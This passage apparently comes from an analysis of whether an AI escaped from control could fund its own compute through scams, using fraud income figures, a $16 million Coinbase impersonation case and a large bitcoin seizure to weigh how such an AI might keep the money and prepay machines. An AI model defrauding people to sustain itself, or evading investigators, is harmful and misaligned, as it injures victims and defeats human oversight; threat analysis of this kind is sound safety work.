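A single big success could make it almost irrelevant whether the AI opens channels faster than defenders close them. Fraud income is uneven enough for this to be a serious possibility. The median scam without AI links took $518 a day, or about $22,000 over 42 days, but the average take of such scams was $719,000, so a few very large ones must account for most of the money.

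In December 2025, prosecutors in Brooklyn charged a 23-year-old man with taking nearly $16 million by posing as customer support for Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, according to ForkLog. If an AI took that much and kept all of it, it could pay to run its own machine for 47 years, a thousand agents for almost a year, or the research cluster for about four and a half months. It would not need 45 channels, and it could take the whole amount from one victim if that victim was rich enough.

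The AI would have to keep the money, though, and investigators work harder on large cases. London's Metropolitan Police seized more than 61,000 bitcoin, worth about £5 billion, in one money-laundering case. Spending the money quickly would leave less to seize, but $16 million would rent one machine for more than 17,000 days, and few providers would take payment that far ahead from a customer they could not identify. The AI could instead pay in advance for a large cluster, but then it could lose most of the money if a single account were closed.
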